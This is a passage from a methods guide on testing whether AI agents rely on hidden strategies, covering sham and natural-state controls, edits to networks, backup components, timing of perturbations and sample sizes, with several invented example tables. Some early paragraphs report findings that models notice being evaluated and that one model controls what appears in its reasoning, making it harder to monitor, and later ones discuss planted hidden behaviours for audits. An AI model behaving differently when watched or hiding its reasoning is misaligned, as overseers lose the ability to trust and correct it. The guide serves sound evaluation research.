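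Wang and colleagues checked 75 combinations of model and provider, and fewer than a third properly continued a sentence that the tester had begun. With the rest, a tester may be able to replace only complete past turns, the type of edit that Opus 4.5 detected least often.

### Models released since

The detection rates for Opus 4.5 may not apply to its successors. Anthropic reported in 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 was slightly more susceptible to prefills than Sonnet 4.6, but this result is about resistance to prefills, not detection of them. Anthropic also found that Sonnet 5 mentioned being under evaluation significantly more often than earlier models, which gives testers another reason to doubt that a reversion reflects the model's ordinary behaviour.

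Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, describes Mythos 5.1 as one of the best models the company has tested at controlling what appears in its reasoning. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. If such a model reverts and its reasoning doesn't mention the edit, the tester has less reason than with Opus 4.5 to conclude that the model didn't notice.

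## Separating a revealed strategy from mere disruption

The main objection to all these tests is that a perturbation may make an agent fail by putting it in an unfamiliar state, rather than by removing the information its strategy used. A push moves the T-maze agent away from the wall that may be storing its cue, but it also suddenly gives the agent a view it may never have seen in training. Such an off-distribution state can disrupt an agent whatever its strategy.

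Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to play Amidar, an Atari game in which the player earns points by walking along the lines of a grid while avoiding five enemies. When they filled in a single line segment before the game began, a trained agent's reward fell about tenfold. The edit hid nothing the agent needed, and even brought it slightly closer to finishing the level. A tester who suspected the agent of relying on that segment could easily have taken the drop as confirmation.

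Researchers can address the objection with two types of control. Some disturb the agent as much as the original perturbation but leave the suspected information unchanged, while others change that information with as little disturbance as possible.

### Five controls on one push

Suppose the corridor of the T-maze is seven cells wide. After a grass cue, two agents walk up a lane near the left wall and turn left at the top. After a sand cue, both use a lane near the right wall. One, the lane agent, stores the cue only in its choice of lane. The other, the fragile agent, remembers the cue but usually stops moving after a sudden change in its view. The table shows how often each agent reaches the left end in 100 runs that start with grass. The numbers are invented.

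| Change made halfway up the corridor | Lane agent | Fragile agent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98 | 98 |
| Push: four cells sideways, into the right-hand lane | 5 | 7 |
| Sham: four cells back down its own lane | 97 | 9 |
| Natural state: walked into the right-hand lane one step at a time | 4 | 94 |
| Irrelevant variable: walls repainted | 96 | 31 |

A perturbation alone doesn't distinguish an agent with a hidden strategy from one that is merely disrupted. Recording where each failed run ended would help, but a disrupted agent can also wander to the wrong place, so the tester still needs controls.

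The sham perturbation interrupts the run in the same way and moves the agent just as far, but leaves it in a lane that still indicates grass. The lane agent succeeds, so the interruption and the distance don't explain its failure after the push. The fragile agent fails again, so its failure after the push isn't evidence that it uses its lane. In a history swap, the sham is to reinstall the agent's own history, as Zhang and colleagues did on the block-and-trays task.

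Deleting information from text often also changes the input's format. *Disclosure-Gated User Simulation for Companion-Agent Evaluation* (2026) studies a model that plays a user and should reveal personal facts only under certain conditions. Every training example listed those conditions, so a prompt without them would look unfamiliar. The paper's placebo prompt keeps the list and its format but attaches the conditions to the wrong facts, leaving only 10.6% correctly paired. If the model does worse with the placebo, an unfamiliar format can't be the reason.

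For the natural-state control, the tester overrides the agent's actions to make it walk across the corridor to the lane it normally uses after sand. This avoids both a sudden jump and an unfamiliar location. The fragile agent now crosses back and turns left, while the lane agent still goes to the wrong end. Neither agent has stood in the sand lane while remembering grass before, but the tester can't remove this mismatch because the test measures the conflict between memory and position.

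Graded sizes show how the failures grow with the disturbance:

| Cells moved | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane agent, sideways | 97 | 51 | 6 | 5 |
| Lane agent, backwards | 98 | 97 | 98 | 97 |
| Fragile agent, sideways | 95 | 70 | 28 | 7 |
| Fragile agent, backwards | 96 | 72 | 30 | 9 |

The lane agent's success collapses when it is moved across the middle of the corridor, and moving it backwards has no effect. The fragile agent does worse the farther it is moved in either direction. A smooth decline would not prove disruption, because an agent can also rely on information that degrades gradually. The comparison with a sham perturbation of the same size matters more than the shape of the curve. *ARB4WM* (2026) makes this comparison for agents that learn a predictive model of their environment. It plots a curve for random visual noise next to the curves for targeted attacks of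 increasing size.

Repainting the walls tests whether the agent reacts badly to any visible change. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a similar control in Breakout. One perturbation recolours the bricks, and the other recolours the score display and the wall above to alter a similar number of pixels. But changes of similar size may not be equally unfamiliar to the network, and the tester is only assuming that what the control changes is irrelevant. An agent that fails when the score display changes colour may have been using the display.

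### Agents with planted strategies

The last control is to run the whole procedure on agents whose strategies the tester already knows. The T-maze network without a memory layer was one such agent. Suppose the tester trains 20 agents that have no memory and so must use their lanes, and 20 others to remember the cue whichever lane they are in. The push alone flags 19 of the first group and 7 of the second as lane users. With the other controls added, it flags 19 and 1. Starting from even odds, the chance that a flagged agent really uses its lane is:

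- Push alone: 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.35) ≈ 0.73
- Push with controls: 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.05) = 0.95

These numbers are also invented, but real calibration works the same way. It needs agents without a planted strategy as well as agents with one, because a test that flags every agent would catch every planted strategy. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026), each of five models with a planted behaviour has a matched control without it. The method briefly trains a small share of a model's parameters on open examples of the behaviour. After this training, the model with the planted behaviour showed it more strongly than its control in all five pairs.

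Planting something easy to find can also show whether a negative result is informative. *What Is This Memory Useful For?* (2026) reports that saved memories helped a language-model agent in 36.0% of cases where they contained the answer, compared with 6.8% for matched control tasks. A separate test with a code planted in the memory made it less likely that the remaining failures occurred because the agent couldn't read the memory at all. The model could still have trouble finding or using ordinary evidence, which is rarely as easy to spot as a code.

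Calibration carries over only if the planted agents resemble the agents of interest. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built 56 language models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour and found that the training method strongly affected how easy they were to audit. Models trained on synthetic documents about the behaviour were easier to audit than models trained on demonstrations of it. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that training a model on one narrow behaviour leaves unusually strong traces inside it, and recommends mixing in as much unrelated training data as possible. *How to train your model organism* (2026) recommends that a planted model show its behaviour reliably and keep its general abilities. A test's success rate on planted agents therefore probably overestimates its success on strategies that arise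 by accident.

### Editing Atari games

Witty and colleagues classify game states by how an agent could reach them. An agent meets on-policy states when it follows its own policy. It doesn't normally reach off-policy states, but another player could. Unreachable states are valid under the game's rules, but no sequence of moves leads to them from the usual start.

The off-policy states suggest practical ways to build a natural-state control. The researchers either let a human or another trained agent play the first few hundred steps before handing over to the agent under test, or made the agent take 10 or 20 random actions partway through its own game. They created the unreachable states by filling in segments, moving the player or changing the enemies before play began. The agent overestimated its future reward in both kinds of state, and by more in the unreachable ones. The comparison isn't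 perfectly clean, because the off-policy states were produced mid-game and the unreachable ones at the start.

The team trained a fresh agent on each type of altered board to check whether the boards offered less reward. Fresh agents earned 77% of the normal reward on boards with filled segments and 90% with a random starting position. The original agent mostly stood still under these two changes, so a lack of reward doesn't explain its failure. With some enemies removed, however, the fresh agent earned only 14%, although the game should have become easier. That training run probably failed, so its result is a poor reference.

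Witty and colleagues also measured how far the network's internal activity in each altered state was from its activity during training. The agent did worst in the states where this distance was largest. A tester can use the same measurement to match a sham perturbation to a real one, since two four-cell moves may produce very different distances.

Some of the same researchers then built a tool for editing games in the middle of play. With Tosch, Clary and colleagues (2019), in *Toybox*, a tester can pause one of three Atari-like games, change its state and resume. Their case studies include several edits that would have been easy to misread:

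- In Breakout, the agent never scored when the ball started out horizontally. No agent could have, because the ball bounced between the side walls forever.
- In Amidar, moving the enemies had no effect when a fixed timetable controlled them, because they jumped straight back to their scheduled places.
- With enemies that did stay near the player, the agent coped surprisingly well by using the jump button. Once the researchers disabled jumping, it died quickly.
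- In Space Invaders, removing shields didn't change where the agent spent its time. But random play also scores fairly well in this version, so the game gives an agent little reason to use the shields.

The tool also let Tosch and colleagues directly test the popular claim that Breakout agents deliberately dig tunnels through the bricks. They cleared all but one brick from a column and measured how soon the agent hit the last one. The agent hit it quickly in a central column but slowly in most others, and it sent the ball to predictable places whatever the board looked like. This is good evidence against deliberate tunnelling in the one agent they tested. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) used counterfactual tests on saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the screen that influence an agent, and concluded that the maps are better for suggesting hypotheses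 than for explaining behaviour.

Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) later used human players as a control in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*. They changed 15 Atari games in ways meant to make them no harder. People's scores rose considerably in 11 games, while IMPALA, the most robust of the standard agents, lost more than half its performance in 10. Earlier work had found that agents playing Pong use the opponent's paddle to locate the ball, since the paddle follows it, so one of the changes freezes the opponent while the ball approaches the agent.

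The human scores suggest that most of the changed games were no harder. However, everyone played the original first, so practice may explain some of the improvement. Blüml and colleagues go further and conclude that the agents consistently learn shortcuts. The specific edit to Pong supports this conclusion for that game. But when only a game's colours changed, a person's success doesn't show that the new screen was familiar to the network, so disruption remains plausible.

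### Edits inside the network

A tester who edits an agent's memory can also create a state the network would never produce. Most research on this problem concerns language models that process a single prompt, but it also involves copying internal values from one run into another, which is the same basic operation as a memory transplant.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* why copying only part of a state is risky. Suppose a state consists of two numbers, and all natural states lie within a circle of radius 1. Combining the first number of the natural state (1, 0) with the second number of the natural state (0, 1) gives (1, 1). This state is √2 ≈ 1.41 from the centre, outside the circle, so it is not natural. The team also tested three common editing methods on real networks, and all three produced states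 measurably different from natural ones.

An unnatural state can even produce the result the tester expects. In one of their examples, a small network assigns an input to class A if any of its three hidden units is active. Natural class-A inputs activate the first or second unit, and class-B inputs activate none. Adding the average difference between the classes to a class-B state changes the network's answer to A, which seems to confirm that this difference represents the class. But for one of the two class-B inputs, the change works only through the third unit, which no natural input activates. Averages can also mislead, because the midpoint of this network's two natural class-A states activates no unit and the network wouldn't assign it to class A.

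Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, had described a related illusion. Suppose a state has two numbers, x and y. The first differs between two prompts but never affects the output, while the second affects the output but is the same for both prompts. The states are (1, 0) for prompt A and (−1, 0) for prompt B. Copying the whole state from A into B changes only x, so the output stays the same. Now copy only the part of the state that lies along the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2:

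(−1, 0) + √2 × (1, 1)/√2 = (0, 1)

This raises y from 0 to 1 and changes the output, although y did not help distinguish the prompts. Makelov and colleagues found such directions in real language models, including when they used methods that search for the direction with the greatest effect. Other researchers dispute their interpretation.

Copying the whole state is a useful check. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) prove in *Whose Effect Is It?* that, to a first approximation, the effects of copying perpendicular parts of a state add up to the effect of copying all of it. In the example, copying along the other diagonal gives (0, −1), so the two parts have effects of +1 and −1 on y, which sum to zero. A part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest of the state pushes the output in the opposite direction. On one benchmark, a widely used search method scored a median of two to three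 times as high as copying the whole state. Most of this excess disappeared when the researchers changed the search's goal from the largest effect to the effect the network itself produces.

Transplanting an agent's whole memory is therefore a better starting point than editing a selected part, though the memory may still clash with the current observation. For partial edits, random edits of the same size can serve as controls. *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026) pairs each directional swap with four matched random controls and analyses a group only if all five edits meet limits fixed in advance. Grant and colleagues recommend reporting how far an edit moves the state away from natural states and repeating the edit in different contexts. They don't have a general method for telling harmful deviations from harmless ones, and some deviations don't affect later computation.

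A perturbation can also be so unfamiliar that it hides a real dependence, as when a language model ignores planted text. *Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026) addressed this by testing several replacements for an agent's reasoning. The agent had to move files without touching locked ones. Rows of dots as long as the original reasoning didn't reproduce its benefit, and neither did reasoning from another episode or even an accurate table of the locks. These results alone could mean that the replacements were too unfamiliar to use. Reasoning written for a history that differed in one lock was more informative. The agent followed that reasoning even when it contradicted the agent's own history, which unfamiliarity alone would not explain.

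### Backups that hide a dependence

The main danger discussed so far is a false alarm, but an agent can also pass a test because something else compensates for what the tester removed. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that disabling one attention layer in a language model, which moves information between words, made another layer contribute more. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) shows how to measure this compensation. If a component directly adds 0.5 to the score of the correct answer, but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the rest of the network has made up 0.3. If the score falls by more than 0.5, the removal has disrupted later components and made them work worse.

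Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, examined three well-studied components that help GPT-2 Small, an early language model, complete sentences with the right person's name. Removing the three changed the model's margin in favour of the right name, originally 2.57, by only 0.28, because eight backup components compensated. Removing all eleven did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

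Gong and colleagues looked for backup components by removing the three main ones and measuring which others became more important. They then repeated the search after removing other sets of three, chosen to do similar damage. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the search scored 0.94 at identifying the known backups when the main three were removed and 0.40 when the other sets were, so damage alone doesn't reveal the backups.

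Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, question whether such components are dormant beforehand. They varied the strength λ of a main component's signal from its natural value (λ = 1) through neutral (0) to the value for the opposite answer (−1). Within this range, the contribution of most of the later components they studied followed a straight line:

contribution = own + γλ

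When γ is negative, the component is a counterweight that always opposes the main signal. Suppose the main component adds 5 and a counterweight subtracts 2. Removing the main signal also removes the opposition, so the total falls by 3 instead of 5, even though nothing new has switched on. The response levelled off beyond λ = −1, so a single large edit could not have revealed the linear relationship. This is a good argument for graded edits within the natural range, but 13 of the 81 components did not clearly fit, and the result doesn't rule out dormant backups elsewhere.

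A model can also restore an idea that a tester removes from its written reasoning. *Thought Branches* describes models that repeat a deleted idea a few sentences later. The researchers therefore regenerated the text until the idea no longer reappeared, and only then measured the effect of removing it. Planning sentences were hard to eliminate, but removing them had large effects.

Behavioural tests need the same kind of joint removal. Suppose a corridor agent stores the cue both in memory and in its choice of lane. It succeeds in 98 of 100 ordinary runs, in 96 after a memory wipe, in 95 after the tester walks it into the other lane, and in only 4 after both. Each change alone has little effect but the two together cause near-total failure, so the agent can use either store when it loses the other. Two perturbations also disturb the agent more than one does, so the tester should pair the wipe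 with a sham in which the agent walks to the other lane and back. If it then succeeds in 95 runs, the extra interruption didn't cause the drop to 4.

Failing to find a backup is weaker evidence. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) reports finding no strong, compact backup after removing a circuit for telling living things from objects, but notes that its search could have missed a backup spread across many connections.

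## Choosing the moment, the measure and the number of trials

A perturbation with good controls can still reveal nothing if it comes before the agent stores the information or after the agent commits to a choice. The tester also has to decide which behaviour to record, when to record it and over how many runs.

### An agent that catches circles and avoids diamonds

In *The Dynamics of Active Categorical Perception in an Evolved Model Agent* (2003), Randall Beer analysed a simulated agent that catches falling circles and avoids falling diamonds. Its controller is a small recurrent network produced by artificial evolution. Beer asked when the agent decides. Clark reports in *Forces, Fields, and the Role of Knowledge in Action* that it decides very near the moment of action, if deciding means committing irreversibly to one response.

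In *Anatomy of a Martian Iguana*, Fitzpatrick evolved an agent to an earlier specification of Beer's. The agent slides left and right along the floor as an object falls. It first approaches the object whatever its shape, then either stays under it or moves away. Fitzpatrick located this decision by switching the object's shape during the fall.

Fitzpatrick repeated the fall many times and switched the shape at a different time in each run. The agent responded to the new shape when the switch came early, but after a late switch it responded as if the old shape were still there, even with the new one in full view. A tester who tried only late switches would have concluded that shape doesn't matter to this agent.

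Fitzpatrick then nudged the activity of one neuron at a time. Nudging three of the five central neurons hardly affected the outcome at any time. Nudging either of the other two could make the agent treat a diamond as a circle, but only during a limited period. This period matched the one found by switching shapes. The activity of all five neurons correlated with the object's shape, so recordings alone would not have singled out those two.

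The agent also had a hidden strategy, which was to tell circles from diamonds by their width. Beer had speculated that such agents distinguish smooth objects from pointed ones. The circle was 30 units wide, while the diamond had sides of 30 and was therefore 30√2 ≈ 42.4 units wide. Fitzpatrick's agent treated a circle enlarged to 42.4 units as a diamond, and a diamond shrunk to 30 units wide as a circle.

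Clark objects to equating a decision with an irreversible commitment, because people often decide firmly and later change their minds, even without new information. The objection also applies to language-model agents, which can write down a plan and then abandon it. Switching the cue at different times shows how late new information can still change the outcome, but not when the agent first began to favour one option.

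### Sweeping the moment of perturbation

To vary the moment of perturbation, the tester saves the complete state at every step of an ordinary run, then runs two branches from each saved state, one with the perturbation and one with a sham. The tester repeats this over many ordinary runs.

Suppose a T-maze agent keeps the cue only in its memory. It sees the cue on steps 1 and 2, turns at the junction on step 10, and then only has to walk straight ahead. The table gives invented success rates out of 100, averaged over both cues.

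| Intervention just before step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory wipe | 98 | 97 | 51 | 49 | 50 | 97 |
| Sham | 98 | 98 | 97 | 98 | 98 | 98 |

A single wipe before step 2 or step 11 would have suggested that the agent has no use for memory.

Episodes often differ in speed, so the tester should define the moment by an event, such as "two steps after the cue leaves view", instead of by a step number. For a language-model agent, the event might be the arrival of a particular tool result. *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (2026) examines agents after a different group of options becomes reliable. In the two open-weight models whose choices it plots turn by turn, a routine emerged within the first few turns and rarely changed afterward, so a tester has little time to influence such a choice.

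The same paper points out that an agent's return to the old group counts as perseveration, or sticking to an outdated routine, only if the agent had learned to use that group before the change. The tester should therefore confirm that the agent has acquired the information before testing whether it still relies on it.

Testing many moments raises the chance of a false alarm. With 20 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, includes Holm's correction, which compares the smallest of the 20 p-values with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. Alternatively, the tester can use the sweep only to choose a moment, then test that moment on fresh runs.

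### Four readouts

| Readout | What it measures | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Next action | Immediate influence on behaviour | The agent may not have begun to act on its decision |
| Branch chosen | Which option the agent commits to | The agent may turn back later |
| Time to recover | The cost of the perturbation | Runs that never recover have no time to record |
| Final success | Whether the task still gets done | The agent may have corrected a wrong choice |

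A success score can miss a wrong decision if the agent replans. *More Than Irrational* (2025) models agents in a T-maze where the cue is an object in a side room that they can revisit. Agents with a 70% chance of losing their memory learned to go back and check the object after they appeared to have forgotten it. If a tester wiped such an agent's memory, it could return to check the object and still reach the right end. Its success score would look normal, but its path and the time it took would show that it had lost the information.

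Reading the result too early causes the opposite error. Fitzpatrick's agent moves toward diamonds before it runs away from them, so its early direction is misleading about the second half of this behavior. The history-swap audit had a similar problem, because its early readouts were ambiguous even though the robots later committed to a target. It is safest to name one main readout in advance and record the whole path.

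Varying the moment of perturbation also varies the time left to respond. In *Augmenting Human Performance with an XR Agent Learning from Online Behavior* (2026), people played a 200-second game in which the correct target changed without warning after 75, 90 or 105 seconds. A player who hit targets at a constant rate would score 32% more hits after the earliest change than after the latest, because 125 seconds remained instead of 95. The researchers therefore measured hits per second. This rate still slightly favours early changes, because a player who needs 20 seconds to adjust loses a larger share of the shorter period after a late change. Counting hits only in the first 95 seconds after each change would remove that difference.

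### What one run is worth

In the T-maze, the agent with memory finished correctly after the push with probability 0.996, and the agent without memory, after a grass cue, with probability 0.107. Suppose a new agent uses one of these two strategies. The likelihood ratio is the probability of a result under one strategy divided by its probability under the other:

- One success: 0.996 / 0.107 ≈ 9.3 in favour of memory
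- One failure: (1 − 0.107) / (1 − 0.996) ≈ 223 in favour of position

Starting from even odds, one success raises the probability that the agent uses memory to about 90%, and one failure raises the probability that it relies on position to about 99.6%. A failure is stronger evidence because an agent with memory almost never fails, whereas an agent without it occasionally ends up on the correct side.

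The ratio of 223 is uncertain. Déletang and colleagues probably saw no failures in about 250 runs, which is compatible with a true failure rate as high as 1.2%. At that rate, the ratio would be about 75.

The tester can multiply the ratios from independent runs, but should also check whether either strategy explains the results well. Three successes and one failure favour memory over position by about 3.6 to 1, but that result has a probability of only 1.6% under memory and 0.4% under position. An agent that recovers 60% of the time, like Carvalho and Nolfi's robot that used both stores, would produce it in 35% of sets of four runs. When neither strategy explains the results well, the tester should add a mixed strategy to the list.

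### How many runs to plan

Most effects are smaller than the one in the T-maze. Suppose the tester wants to detect a fall from 95% success after a sham to 85% after the real perturbation, with an 80% chance of detecting it and a 5% chance of a false alarm. The number of independent episodes needed in each arm is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.95 × 0.05 + 0.85 × 0.15) / (0.95 − 0.85)² ≈ 137

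The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level and the 0.84 to 80% power. A slightly different version of the formula gives 141, so about 140 episodes per arm is a reasonable plan. Detecting a fall to 90% would take about 430 per arm.

Researchers often test language-model agents with far fewer runs than this, although the agents' results vary a great deal. On an expense-reimbursement task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), the same Qwen model scored 0.80 in one run and 0.10 in another. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) analyzed 60,000 runs on SWE-Bench Verified and found that success rates based on one run per task differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run was used. The paper recommends several runs per task and a power calculation beforehand.

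Setting the temperature to zero, which makes a model pick its most probable next word, doesn't eliminate variation between runs. Bjarnason and colleagues still found standard deviations above 1.5 points. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, because doing so changes the behaviour under study and can increase the differences between questions.

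The usual 95% interval, the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, is misleading when every run succeeds. If 100 perturbed runs all succeed, the estimated standard error is zero, so the interval has zero width. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) describe this failure in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* and recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals for small samples. An agent with failure rate p passes all 100 runs with probability (1 − p)¹⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.03. The 100 successes therefore rule out failure rates above about 3% with 95% confidence, but not lower ones. Ruling out a rate of 1% with the same confidence takes 299 runs without a failure.

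### Paired seeds

Comparing two branches from the same saved state removes the variation that comes from easy and hard starting points. Miller gives the standard error of a paired difference as:

SE = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × r × SE_A × SE_B)

Here A and B are the two arms and r is the correlation between their scores. If the standard errors are equal and r is 0.5, the variance halves. Miller's worked example gives a reduction of only a third because of an arithmetic error.

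Detecting a fall in success rate from 95% to 85% would take the fewest pairs of runs if the perturbation made 10% of runs fail and never made a run succeed that would otherwise have failed. About 75 to 80 pairs would then be enough, or roughly 155 runs instead of 280.

Two branches that start with the same seed can still have different chance events later. If the perturbed branch draws one extra random number, every later draw shifts. Using separate random streams for the agent and for each part of its environment reduces this problem. If a hosted language model offers no reliable seed, the tester can run several continuations with the perturbation and several without it, all from the same snapshot, and compare the averages.

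### Repeated runs are not independent

Those continuations form a cluster, because they share a history. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025), the measure of this is the intraclass correlation ρ, the share of the total variance that comes from differences between clusters. With m runs in each cluster, n runs are worth about:

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Fourteen continuations from each of ten snapshots make 140 runs. If ρ, the correlation between runs from the same snapshot, is 0.5, they estimate the average about as precisely as 19 independent runs. In a paired design, the relevant ρ is that of the differences between arms.

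Miller found that allowing for clusters tripled the standard error on one reading test, from 0.44 to 1.34. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) handles the problem by resampling whole questions together with all their paraphrases. Bowyer and colleagues found that the clustered standard errors Miller recommends still gave intervals that were too narrow when there were only a few clusters. Adding snapshots usually helps more than adding continuations of each snapshot.

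Training runs are another level of clustering, and their number is the hardest for reinforcement-learning researchers to increase. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, report that 3 to 10 training runs per task are typical. They ran five algorithms 100 times each on a set of 26 Atari games and found that published scores could easily mislead. For example, the algorithm DER may be better than OTR, although OTR had the higher published score. They estimate that 50 to 100 runs are needed for the median score across games.

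Perturbing one agent a thousand times can establish what that agent does, but it tests only one training run. If a tester trains five agents and none has the hidden strategy, the same training method could still produce it in up to 45% of runs, at 95% confidence (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05).

### Claiming that a perturbation has no effect

Agarwal and colleagues warn that a nonsignificant result doesn't show that there is no effect. Suppose 19 of 20 runs succeed after a sham and 17 of 20 after the perturbation. The difference is far from significant, but a 90% interval for the drop in success rate, built from Wilson intervals, extends from −7 to +28 points, so the perturbation might do nothing or might cause a quarter of the runs to fail.

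An equivalence test assumes there is a meaningful effect unless the data rule it out. The tester first chooses a margin, the largest difference that would be too small to matter, and claims "no meaningful effect" only if the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies within that margin. This is equivalent to running two one-sided tests, each at the 5% level. If the true success rate is 95% in both arms and the margin is 5 points, the test needs about 325 independent episodes per arm to have an 80% chance of passing.

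The margin should depend on the consequences of being wrong. With a margin of 5 percentage points, a test could miss a strategy that takes over in one run out of 25, which may be acceptable in a game but not in a machine that handles chemicals. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes a design that fixes the bounds in advance, runs a null test on two samples from the same model, and includes positive controls with known effects.

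### Fixing exclusions in advance

Suppose 95 of 100 runs succeed after a sham perturbation. After the real one, 76 succeed, 4 reach the wrong end and 20 time out. If the tester drops the timeouts as technical failures, the success rate is 76 out of 80, or 95%, and the perturbation appears to have had no effect. Akkaya and colleagues avoided a related problem with their robot hand by plotting failures separately from flip times.

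Excluding a trial is safe if the decision depends only on what happened before the perturbation, such as whether the agent saw the cue. Testers can also exclude trials in which the perturbation did not take effect, provided they check this without knowing the outcome and apply the same check to both arms. Timeouts, crashes and refusals after the perturbation count as results. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) found that completion rates varied across tasks and agent configurations, and supports calls to report them alongside scores.

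The tester should fix the main readout in advance for the same reason. Agarwal and colleagues found that some Atari researchers reported the best score reached during training, while others reported the score at the end. When they scored DER by the method used for a rival algorithm, CURL, it scored far above CURL's published results.

### A one-page protocol

1. List the strategies that could explain ordinary success. Write down where each would send the agent after the perturbation.
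2. Choose a sham that interrupts the agent equally but preserves the tested information. If possible, prepare agents with known strategies as positive and negative controls.
3. Sweep the moment in pilot runs to find when the agent takes in the information and when it commits. Don't reuse these runs in the main test.
4. Fix the moment by an event. Fix one main readout and the time at which to take it.
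5. Fix the smallest effect worth detecting, the equivalence margin and the number of runs, with an allowance for clustering.
6. Write the exclusion rules, and count timeouts as outcomes.
7. From each saved state, run the perturbed and sham branches with matched seeds. Cover every value of the cue.
8. Check that the perturbation took effect before looking at the outcome.
9. Score the runs without knowing which arm they came from.
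10. Report the counts for every outcome, cue and arm, the interval for the difference, the number of independent clusters, and every moment and exclusion tried.

Below, X stands for the suspected source of information, such as the agent's position. Each statement applies only to the agent, task and moment tested.

| Result | Justified wording |
|---|---|
| Perturbed runs go where the altered X points; sham runs succeed | "The agent's choice depends on X." |
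| Perturbed runs fail in no consistent direction; sham runs succeed | "The agent needs something that the perturbation changed. Its strategy remains unidentified." |
| Perturbed and sham runs fail equally often | "The interruption disrupts the agent. The test is uninformative about X." |
| The first choice changes but final success doesn't | "X affects the agent's first choice, which it usually corrects." |
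| Some runs follow X and others follow memory | "The agent can use both. How it combines them is unknown." |
| The interval lies within the margin, and the positive control worked | "Changing X alters success by less than the margin. The agent may have a backup." |
| The interval includes zero but extends beyond the margin | "The result is inconclusive. A fall as large as the interval's upper end remains possible." |
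| No failures in 100 independent perturbed runs | "The failure rate after this perturbation is below about 3%, with 95% confidence." |
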